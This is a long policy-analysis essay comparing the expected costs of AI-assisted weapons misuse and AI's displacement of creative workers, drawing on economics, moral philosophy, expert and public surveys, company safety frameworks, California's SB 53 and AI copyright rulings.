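Suppose better evidence confirmed that the break-even point is 410,000 displaced workers a year and that AI displaces 450,000. Displacement would then have the larger expected cost, by about a tenth. Many people would still call weapons misuse the worse harm, and others would put displacement first even if its expected cost were smaller. Some distrust averages when one of the harms could be enormous. Others think a ranking should also depend on who suffers, who caused the harm and whether anyone can repair it.

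### Extreme outcomes

An expected loss can depend almost entirely on disasters that nobody has ever seen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an epidemic killing 10,000 people has a 1% chance each year, and that each tenfold increase in deaths divides that chance by five.

| Deaths in the epidemic | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 200 |
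| 1 million | 0.04% | 400 |
| 10 million | 0.008% | 800 |

Every row adds more than the one above it, so the total depends on where the table stops. Economists call a distribution fat-tailed when its extreme outcomes become rarer this slowly.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails are hard to avoid. Even if disasters follow a bell curve, on which extremes are very rare, people have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of past cases. Allowing for errors in that estimate makes the tail fatter. As disasters get larger, their probability then falls more slowly than their harm to human welfare rises, so the expected loss has no upper limit. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

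To get a finite answer, he had to put a value on the survival of civilisation, and nobody knows the right value. In one of his examples, a catastrophe that ends all life has a 0.5% chance. If survival is worth 1,000 times what a person consumes in a year, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to remove that risk. If it is worth 100 times annual consumption, which is close to the usual value of a statistical life, the same formula gives 33%.

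This reasoning favours ranking weapons misuse first. Weitzman pointed out that a fat tail matters less when a risk threatens only one small part of what a society has. Creative workers can't lose more than all of their creative pay, which is 10 to 50 times what they have probably lost so far. An epidemic as deadly as the influenza of 1918 would kill 50 million people, by a common estimate of that toll. At 12,000 deaths a year, it would take more than 4,000 years to reach the same total.

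But Nordhaus (2010) stressed that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Weitzman knew of no evidence about biotechnology as striking as the climate studies he used. He also denied that his result meant spending everything on one danger. He mainly wanted more research on how likely the worst cases are and how to make them less likely.

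A stronger dislike of extreme outcomes doesn't always move bioterrorism up the list either. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that a society can't judge large catastrophes one at a time. In its simplest example, two catastrophes would each halve future consumption. Preventing one is worth 40% of consumption, but preventing both is worth only 60%, because each further sacrifice hurts more as people become poorer. If preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, society should prevent exactly one, even though either looks worth preventing by itself.

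Martin and Pindyck then tried rough numbers for seven real dangers. They assumed that bioterrorism strikes about once every 25 years, does harm equal to a 3% fall in consumption, and would cost 3% of consumption to prevent. It was worth preventing with moderate aversion to risk, but not with high aversion, because rarer and larger disasters, such as a climate catastrophe, then took priority. They treated the death of a given share of the population as at least five times as bad as an equal percentage fall in consumption, so the result does not come from undervaluing lives. They called their estimates speculative, and an epidemic started by terrorists might look more like their "mega-virus", which was worth preventing in both cases. Safeguards on AI models should also cost far less than 3% of consumption. For a few projects that small, Martin and Pindyck accept the usual method of comparing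 each project's benefit with its cost.

A more serious problem is that tiny guessed probabilities could justify almost any conclusion. A one-in-a-million chance each year that an AI-designed virus kills all 8 billion people adds 8,000 expected deaths a year, two thirds of Righetti's main estimate. A one-in-100,000 chance adds 80,000, which is enough to decide the ranking by itself. No evidence can show which probability is closer to the truth. Someone who worries about culture could just as easily assign a one-in-a-million chance that the loss of human art leads civilisation to collapse.

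### Precaution without probabilities

Some philosophers would ignore the probabilities when they are this uncertain. Under the "maximin" rule, a society picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls thought the rule made sense when three conditions hold: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, people care little about what they give up by playing safe, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes. Stephen Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, which would rule out far-fetched scenarios such as bad art causing civilisation to collapse. Biological weapons pass this test more easily, because natural epidemics have killed millions and states have built such weapons.

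*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses whether this reasoning could apply to AI. Rawls's condition about reliable probabilities holds only in part for weapons misuse, because Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI, 0.15% to 13%, is very wide but still informative. Whether people would care about what they give up depends on the safeguard. A ban on capable models would sacrifice useful medical research, while a filter that blocks questions about making a pathogen would take almost nothing away from most users. The rule therefore supports the filter much more strongly than the ban.

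In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive in a few situations, including some with fat tails or unknown probabilities. Earlier writers applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that he thinks now look badly out of date. He had argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a strict duty to avoid every possible danger forbids all options, because doing nothing is dangerous too. A ban on AI in biology, for example, could lead to deaths by delaying a vaccine.

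A regulator can sometimes act without settling on a probability. Sunstein gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, which is worth having anywhere in that range. The same may be true of safeguards against weapons misuse. Even at the low ends of Righetti's ranges, the new AI abilities add about 1,050 expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million a death, preventing nine tenths of those would be worth roughly $8 billion a year. This estimate is crude because it subtracts the low end of one range from the low end of another, and the true figure could be lower. But if safeguards cost well under $8 billion a year, they are probably worth having even if weapons misuse turns out to be the smaller harm.

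### Harm that is already happening

Illustrators are losing work now, while an AI-assisted epidemic may never happen. On one view, people who are already being harmed have a stronger claim to attention than the hypothetical victims of an attack. The evidence that illustrators are losing work is also better than the guesses used to calculate expected deaths from an epidemic.

The expected cost already allows for the chance that no attack will happen. The estimate is 12,000 deaths a year, rather than millions, because an epidemic is unlikely in any given year. Reducing the estimate again because the attack is hypothetical would count that improbability twice. If an attack did happen, its victims would be as real as today's illustrators. If present harms always came first, society would never prevent a new kind of disaster, because there is always some present harm.

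Prevention can't undo the loss of commissions that artists suffered last year. It can only reduce future displacement, which is far more certain than an attack but hasn't happened yet. Existing losses are a good reason to support displaced artists, but they don't make displacement the larger harm. An ambulance crew helps the injured driver before anyone redesigns the junction, even if the junction will cause many more injuries.

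### Can many smaller losses outweigh a few deaths?

The break-even calculation treats about 34 displaced workers as equal to one death. Many people would reject any such exchange rate. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man trapped by an accident in a television station's transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match watched by a huge audience. Scanlon thought they should do so, no matter how many viewers it would annoy.

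According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so the small complaints of a million people do not add up to a large one. If this is right, no number of lost commissions can outweigh a death.

Refusing to add up losses looks much worse in other cases. Suppose five swimmers are stranded on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock before the tide covers both. Each swimmer has the same complaint about being left to drown, so comparing complaints one at a time seems to give the lifeguard no reason to save the five rather than the one. Some of Scanlon's defenders reply that the sixth swimmer's claim cancels the claim of one of the five, and that the remaining four claims then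 favor saving the five. This reply works only when the losses are equal. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a choice between giving one person 40 more years of life and giving five more years each to that person and a million others. He thought it clearly false that we should choose the 40 years.

A middle position, often called the Relevance View, allows smaller losses to be added together if they are serious enough compared with the largest loss. Van Gils, in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, offers Scanlon's followers one version of it. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, goes further and argues that a morality built on individuals' claims can itself justify adding those claims together. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon wrote that developing his specific moral theory "may well have been" a mistake, but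 he could believe this and still hold that Jones should be saved.

On the middle position, a lost $500 fee can't be weighed against a death, but a ruined career might be. The estimate of 450,000 displaced workers comes from adding up partial losses, so if only severe losses count, the number falls, perhaps far below the break-even point.

Refusing to add up small losses also means refusing to add up small gains, and in the earlier market example, many small gains outweighed the illustrators' losses. If a million football fans can't outweigh Jones, a million cheap pictures can't outweigh an illustrator's career either. On this view, displacement is therefore a more serious harm than economists usually consider it, though still less serious than deaths.

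It is also unclear how to compare complaints when one is about a risk. Among 8 billion people, 12,000 expected deaths a year give each person an annual risk of about 1.5 in a million, worth about $13 at the value of life used earlier. The moderate estimate of a displaced worker's loss is $258,000, so the illustrator has by far the larger complaint before an attack, but after one, each person killed has lost more than any illustrator. Comparing only the risks would let a company expose everyone to a tiny danger that it expects to kill thousands, while considering only the eventual losses would forbid driving, because some driver will certainly kill someone. Adding up the expected deaths avoids both results, which is a strong argument for doing so.

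### Losses that money can repair

If two harms have the same expected cost and society can undo only one of them later, it seems sensible to worry more about the other. Society can compensate people for lost income, but it can't reverse deaths. Displacement also develops over years, so governments have time to notice it and respond. An epidemic could spread across the world in weeks, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

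Compensating displaced workers seems affordable. Paying 450,000 workers a year $112,000 each, the estimated value of their lost pay, would cost about $50 billion a year. American users alone are thought to gain $172 billion a year from AI chatbots, more than three times as much, although a government could not easily tax a benefit that nobody pays for.

But compensation repairs a loss only if someone pays it. Anthropic's settlement, for instance, does not cover lost work. If an illustrator loses her home because she can't pay the rent, it doesn't help her that those who gained from generative AI could have afforded to compensate her.

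Some of the loss also can't be repaired. If losing creative work shortens lives as much as the moderate estimate assumes, more than half of the harm comes from early deaths, which are as irreversible as deaths in an epidemic, unless help comes in time to prevent them. Money also can't fully replace work that someone loved. The argument still holds for the purely financial part of the loss, if somebody actually compensates the workers.

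### Is losing to a machine a wrong?

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person who succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's disappointment and wasted effort. He thought society was still better off letting people compete, and that losers had no right to protection unless the winner had used fraud, treachery or force. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later compared people to swimmers in separate lanes, who may each try to win even though the others must then lose.

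American law is broadly consistent with this view. Under an influential summary quoted in *Application of Antitrust Principles to Business Tort Claims*, a business may take a competitor's prospective customers as long as it uses no "wrongful means" and does not unlawfully restrain trade. If this reasoning applies to AI, an illustrator who loses a client to cheaper AI pictures has suffered a loss but has not been wronged, unlike the victim of a biological attack.

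Critics of AI companies can accept nearly all of this and still deny that the competition is fair. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished between interests that bad luck blocks and interests that people "invade". His fuller account defines harm, in the sense that matters to law, as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. An illustrator who loses work to AI clearly suffers a setback, and critics say it is wrongful because the company trained the competing product on her pictures without asking or paying her.

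Her complaint may not depend on winning a copyright case. Cornell (2020), in *Competition Wrongs*, argues that dishonest business tactics can wrong a competitor without violating any of her rights. In one of his examples, a former employee of a Florida property company recognised its customers in the street by their big envelopes of sales literature, and persuaded them to cancel their contracts and buy from him instead. The company did not own its customers, and federal law allowed them to cancel, but a court still held that he had wrongfully interfered with its business.

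Defenders of AI training compare it to the way every artist learns from other people's work without paying, but a student who learns from an illustrator's pictures won't go on to produce millions of competing ones. A better objection is that fair training might not have saved many jobs. If developers had used only licensed pictures and the results had been nearly as good, clients would have replaced almost as many illustrators. Most of the lost income would then be due to ordinary competition, and the wrong would be using the pictures without permission or payment. If good image generators could not have existed without the unlicensed pictures, the unfairness accounts for far more of the loss. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

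Fairness doesn't change the size of the loss. Mill himself described the disappointed competitors as suffering. His argument is about when society should interfere, so someone can accept it and still think displacement causes more suffering than weapons misuse.

### Someone else's crime

AI displaces artists when customers use it as its makers intended, while a weapons attack requires someone else to commit a terrible crime. It seems natural to hold an AI company more responsible for the displacement than for the attack.

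Displacement, like weapons misuse, depends on another person's choice, because a client has to decide not to hire the illustrator. The difference is that only the attacker breaks the law. A company can usually assume that its customers will obey the law, but this is a weak excuse for a company like Anthropic, which already assumes its models could help someone make a weapon.

Intention doesn't separate the harms very well either. Under the traditional doctrine of double effect, it is wrong to aim at an innocent person's death, but causing the same death as a side effect may be permissible. AI companies presumably aim to make money, so both harms are side effects, though a company that advertises its product as a way to stop hiring illustrators comes closer to intending the displacement. Scanlon rejects the doctrine itself. He thinks intentions help predict what people will do but do not directly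 determine what they are permitted to do.

Mill discussed a similar problem with the sale of poison. If people used poison only for murder, he wrote, the state could rightly ban it. Because it also had innocent uses, he preferred to make sellers record each buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose, which would hardly trouble honest customers. Anthropic's application process for Mythos is a similar precaution. Mill also thought the state could demand more from sellers who profit from misuse. That applies more to a liquor seller than to an AI company, which earns very little from terrorists and could lose a great deal after an attack.

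Weighting each harm by a company's share of the blame can reverse the ranking, but it doesn't show which harm is larger. Suppose a company deserves a tenth of the blame for 12,000 deaths and all of the blame for displacement. The deaths then count as 1,200, the break-even point falls to 41,000 workers, and displacement is by far the larger harm attributed to the company. Blame doesn't divide this way, because an attacker's guilt does not reduce the guilt of someone who knowingly helped him. Even if it did, the shares would only help us decide whom to sue or punish, because a person who dies in an epidemic loses just as much however many people are to blame.

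### Which arguments fit together?

Weitzman's and Scanlon's arguments both favour putting weapons misuse first, but no one can consistently use both. Weitzman's depends on adding up everyone's losses, so that a huge number of unlikely deaths can dominate the total, and Scanlon's depends on not letting numbers dominate in that way. Anyone who multiplies 8 billion lives by one in a million has accepted adding up losses across people, and must also accept that enough ruined careers could outweigh a death.

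The arguments from compensation and fair competition also conflict, though less obviously. If artists displaced by fair competition have suffered no wrong, they may have no claim to compensation and will probably not get any. Their losses then remain, and it doesn't matter that money could have repaired them. People who rank displacement lower because money can repair it should therefore support compensating the artists.

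Someone could consistently put weapons first because of concern about extreme outcomes and still support real compensation for artists. They could also accept Mill's views on both competition and poisons, as long as the compensation is a matter of public policy and not something the losers can demand as a right. The case for putting displacement first is strongest when it combines unfair training, losses that have already happened and the companies' direct part in causing them. Together these support the claim that artists have the strongest complaint against AI companies today. Someone can accept that claim and also believe that weapons misuse has the larger expected cost, because what companies owe is a separate question from how much society stands to lose.

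## How do experts and the public rank the two harms?

Experts on AI risk tend to rank weapons misuse above creative job displacement. The public worries a lot about jobs, but polls seldom ask about biological weapons.

The most detailed expert ranking comes from MIT and the University of Queensland. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 kinds of risk in MIT's AI Risk Repository, including those covering creative work and weapons.

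### How the experts gave their ratings

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, they see how the others answered, read their reasons with the names removed, and can change their own answers. Experts who misread a definition have a chance to notice, and nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

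Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, two of which are shown here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
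| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The other eight kinds include damage to infrastructure, the environment, democracy and privacy. MIT FutureTech, one of the research groups behind the study, told the experts to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm at the highest level that applied. An event that killed nobody but cost $200 billion would therefore count as catastrophic.

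An expert who gave 50 points to "substantial", 30 to "severe" and 20 to "catastrophic" would have put the average severity at 3.7 and the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The experts allocated points twice for each risk, first assuming that governments and companies would take no further steps against AI risks, then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

### Weapons, unemployment and creative work

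| Category | Experts who rated it | Average severity without new efforts | Chance of catastrophe without new efforts | Chance of catastrophe with new efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 3.44 or lower | over 10% | 11% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 51 | 3.44 or lower | over 5% | 5% to 10% |

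Without new efforts, weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity with two other risks, competition between AI developers or states and AI with "dangerous capabilities", which include helping to develop weapons. The experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers advise against adding percentages such as this and the 21.0% because the categories overlap.

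Creative job displacement ranked outside the top five. With new efforts, its chance of causing a catastrophe is lower than that of weapons misuse, though the gap could be as small as two percentage points.

Weapons misuse and general job loss are almost level, at 12% and 11%, once governments and companies make these efforts. The averages come from 84 and 66 people, and the 95% range for the weapons figure without new efforts is 15.1% to 27.5%, so a one-point gap means very little. The experts evidently thought that precautions would help a lot against weapons misuse and less against unemployment. One wrote that inequality is "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that changes such as the replacement of human labour may also require labour protections and competition policy, because guardrails on AI models may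 not be enough.

Average severity is a poor guide to expected harm because it treats the step from "minor" to "substantial" as equal to the step from "severe" to "catastrophic", although the higher levels involve vastly more money and many more deaths. False information scored 3.44, nearly as much as weapons and cyberattacks, but its chance of catastrophe was only 12.8%. The chance of catastrophe is more useful for this comparison, provided the experts meant similar things by "catastrophe".

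### A million deaths or $100 billion?

The experts probably did not all mean the same thing by "catastrophe". The weapons category also includes hacking, and one expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion within five years. If those losses count, a catastrophe is practically certain, so many of the experts behind the 21% average must have been thinking of something else.

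The 21% is not the panel's estimate for biological weapons. In the earlier biosecurity survey, the estimated risk of a human-caused epidemic was 1.5% a year once AI could match top virologists, or about 7% over five years. That epidemic could also be a tenth as deadly as the catastrophe in the Delphi study.

The two thresholds also differ greatly in value. At $8.75 million a life, a million deaths amount to a loss of $8.75 trillion, nearly 88 times the $100 billion threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not match. They needed one scale for 24 very different risks, and any such scale would have this problem to some degree.

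Job losses can reach the financial threshold without anyone dying. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would be $100 billion and therefore "catastrophic", even if society was flourishing. The same expert noted that 200 graphic designers who earn $50,000 each would together lose $10 million in a year without work, which counts as "substantial".

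Creative displacement may also be close to the $100 billion threshold for "catastrophic" harm. By the earlier moderate estimate, the creative workers displaced each year lose about $50 billion in pay, so the total would reach the threshold after two years. But that estimate uses American wages. If the average creative worker earns a fifth as much, the five-year total is about $50 billion, which falls in a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". The gap exists because the researchers raised the lower limit for "catastrophic" from $10 billion during testing but left the upper limit for "severe" at $10 billion.

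The experts may have given the creative entry a low chance of catastrophe because they subtracted what buyers gain, or because the full version of the scale describes a $100 billion loss as "economic collapse". That is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so an expert who took the phrase literally would have imagined a loss much larger than $100 billion.

None of the ten kinds of harm covers culture, so experts had no suitable column to record a fear that novels would all sound alike. The creative entry's rating is therefore better evidence about economic harm than about cultural loss.

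At least one rater also read the entry very broadly and counted deaths in self-driving car crashes, reasoning that automation devalues a driver's attention.

### Whose ranking is it?

The experts were specialists in AI risk who had at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI governance, or at least three substantial publications on the subject. Working as a virologist or an illustrator was not enough to qualify. Many panelists came from universities and only nine from leading AI companies. Of the panelists whose region was recorded, 79% were in Europe or North America.

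The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. The respondents were therefore not a random sample, even of AI risk specialists. People who are worried about AI have more reason to take part, which probably raised all the estimates. This would change the ranking only if people worried about weapons were more likely to take part than people worried about work.

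Each expert rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so different groups rated weapons (84 people) and the creative entry (51 people). If people who study weapons are especially alarmed by them, the comparison partly reflects differences between the raters.

Another question in the study avoids this problem. All the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. The creative entry was not among the five most popular choices, so at most 21.6% chose it. If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The result supports the claim that AI risk specialists worry more about weapons than about creative work, but nearly three quarters of the experts left weapons out of their top three.

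The experts also rated how vulnerable different industries are, but the two ratings that cover creative work don't measure the risk to creative jobs specifically. Arts, entertainment and recreation, a category that includes casinos, sports teams and fitness centres, came out near the bottom. Publishing, film, music recording and broadcasting belong to "information", which the experts considered one of the most vulnerable industries, largely because of disinformation and lost privacy.

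Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts generally give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The order of the risks is therefore more believable than the percentages. But the order may also be out of date, because it is from late 2025 and AI has improved at both biology and creative work since then.

### What the public worries about

The American public is much more worried about AI's effect on jobs than AI experts are. The Pew Research Center surveyed both groups in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found that 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned about AI leading to job loss, compared with 25% of the experts. Pew's experts mostly worked on AI itself rather than on its risks, so they are not directly comparable with the Delphi panel.

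In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% were concerned that people could use it to stir up political chaos. The 77% figure is about political misuse, so the poll doesn't show how the public ranks biological weapons.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came closer to a ranking in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked 2,000 American adults about 13 problems that AI might cause, including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and unemployment. People rated surveillance, fake content, cyberattacks and threats to data privacy highest for both likelihood and importance. Unemployment was not among the top four. But they ran the survey in 2018, before chatbots could produce usable illustrations, and opinions about jobs have probably changed a lot since.

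These polls measure worry, which depends on how likely something seems as well as how bad it would be. A copywriter can worry about her job and never think about smallpox, yet still say that an epidemic would be far worse. Pollsters usually ask how concerned people are rather than which harm would be worse. The polls also ask about jobs in general, and someone who fears for an office job may not care much about illustrators.

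### Dread

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why people fear some dangers more than their death tolls seem to justify. In one study, he and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth, close to where its yearly death toll would place it.

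The League members thought nuclear power killed very few people in an average year, but they expected an enormous toll in a disastrous one. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic described two qualities that explain much of how people rate hazards. A hazard ranks high on "dread" if it seems uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic, and if people have no choice about being exposed. It ranks high on the "unknown" if it is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Dread was the better predictor of how risky people thought something was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

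An AI-assisted epidemic has nearly all of these qualities. Losing commissions is frightening for the person affected, but it happens gradually, kills nobody directly and resembles many earlier economic changes. People asked to compare the two would therefore probably put weapons first, even if they believed the expected harms were equal.

Slovic argued that people care about things a death toll leaves out, such as whether a risk is fair and whether its victims accepted it, and he did not think this made them irrational. Those concerns are reasonable, and some of them are reasons to rank the harm to artists higher, since artists didn't choose to have their pictures used for training.

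But people do make plain mistakes about frequency. In the 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues found that Americans thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed roughly 15 times as many. Dramatic deaths make the news and are easier to remember. Stories about AI and bioweapons, or about a famous illustrator who lost her livelihood, could distort people's judgement in the same way.

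Slovic's experts could correct their impressions of nuclear power with accident records and years of operating data. Nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted biological attacks, so the Delphi panel had less of an advantage over the public there than Slovic's experts did. Its advantage was probably larger on unemployment, where there are at least some data.

Fear also has consequences. Slovic called an accident a "signal" if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed very few people but kept a US Senate office building closed for about three months. A small attack in which a chatbot had clearly helped could also have a much larger effect than its death toll would suggest. Even ten thousand lost commissions don't have this kind of effect, because they are lost one at a time.

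### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think this imbalance in fear is already doing damage. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter ignored harms AI companies were already causing, including "worker exploitation and massive data theft". That June, the journal Nature published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*.

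The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her colleagues made a similar case in *AI and the falling sky* (2024). They began with a Buddhist tale in which a hare feels a fruit fall on its head, decides the earth is ending and starts a stampede. They argued that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts from harms that are already happening, including the displacement of creative work.

AI researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan replied to this kind of criticism in *Time* in 2023. They took the catastrophic risks seriously and argued that society can address both kinds of harm. That is surely true in principle, since a country can fight crime and cure diseases in the same year, but the critics' claim is about what happens in practice, and it can be tested.

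Much of this argument concerns AI that escapes human control and wipes out humanity. AI helping someone make a known virus is a less speculative danger, and companies already test for it. Someone who finds the stories about runaway AI absurd can still take weapons misuse seriously.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran the best-known test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed different groups news headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms such as biased systems, or AI's benefits. They then measured how concerned participants were about different risks. They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable pattern afterwards.

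The catastrophe headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about AI ending humanity. The experiments had enough participants that they would probably have detected a sizeable distraction effect. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that frightened readers forget everything else.

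But reading a few headlines differs from following the news for years, and the experiments did not focus on illustrators' jobs or weapons information. The experiments also measured the opinions of ordinary people, while the critics worry at least as much about what editors, funders and lawmakers do.

People can become more worried about catastrophe without worrying less about jobs, but a parliamentary committee has limited time. Suppose the public's concern about job loss is 7 out of 10 and its concern about catastrophe is 4. A committee that divided 20 hours of AI hearings in proportion would give jobs almost 13 hours. If alarming headlines then raised concern about catastrophe to 6 while concern about jobs stayed at 7, the pattern Hoes and Gilardi found, jobs would get less than 11 hours.

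The alarm could also lead the committee to take AI more seriously and set aside 30 hours. Jobs would then get about 16 of them, more than before the headlines. Survey experiments cannot show which of these happens. To find out, researchers would have to follow hearings, research grants and bills over several years and compare what each harm received before and after the alarm about catastrophe grew.

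## How do laws and company rules treat each harm, and must a society choose?

Companies and lawmakers try to prevent weapons misuse before anyone attempts it, but they mostly don't address creative displacement until an artist sues. The court then decides whether a company could use her work without paying, which doesn't settle whether she should still have a job.

### Which abilities trigger which safeguards

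OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|---|
| High | Give someone with basic technical training meaningful help to make a known threat | Safeguards against misuse before release, and security against theft of the model |
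| Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a pathogen from start to finish without a person | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

The High threshold counts help beyond what 2021 tools could give, so it includes risk that builds up over successive releases. Anthropic followed similar rules when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025.

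OpenAI sets thresholds like these only for a risk that meets five conditions. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, not possible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Creative displacement might meet the first four criteria in OpenAI's framework. At American wages, the moderate estimate of lost pay was about $50 billion a year, or $200 billion over four years. It fails the fifth criterion because it develops slowly and money can repair part of the harm, though the framework doesn't make anyone responsible for paying that money.

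The promises on weapons are also weaker than they look. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the company's standard for safeguards "super vague", because safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk and nobody outside the company can tell how much is sufficient. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The second release might add little danger, but if every company reasons this way, one careless company can set the standard for all.

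Still, companies apply the thresholds to their own products. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models no higher than High.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this voluntary system into law. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits with little human oversight. Information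 that people could easily find without AI doesn't count, so the definition includes a rough test of marginal risk.

No number of lost commissions could meet this definition, because lost income is not damage to property and artists lose work through thousands of separate decisions. Dividing the financial threshold by the number of deaths also implies that a death is worth about $20 million, more than twice the $8.75 million that Righetti used. If OpenAI's "severe harm" means 2,000 people or $200 billion, the same calculation gives $100 million. Nobody chose these thresholds as exchange rates between deaths and money, but both pairs favour acting on deaths before financial losses.

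SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk and lets each developer decide how much is acceptable. Developers that break the rules face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has separate chapters on safety and copyright. Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety chapter but refused to sign the copyright one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with both the code and SB 53, lists four kinds of systemic risk, none of which concerns jobs or culture: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model.

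A company that signs the safety chapter still has a lot of freedom. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that companies use different methods and baselines, so regulators can't easily compare their biological tests. Companies also give less consistent attention to programmes that offer selected users a less restricted model. GovAI recommends reporting uplift in a standard format and tying each threshold to a named response.

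### Copyright law in late 2026

As of early November 2026, American courts had not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). The dispute is about fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market.

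In September, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training, and it decided against the AI company, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had built a search engine for lawyers. Its contractors wrote training questions based on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at a rival service, Westlaw, attach to court opinions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that this was not fair use, because ROSS had used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw and meant to compete with it directly.

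ROSS had argued that its customers never saw a headnote. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that the court focused on the purpose of the finished product rather than the intermediate use of headnotes. ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, but using the headnotes was quicker. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying".

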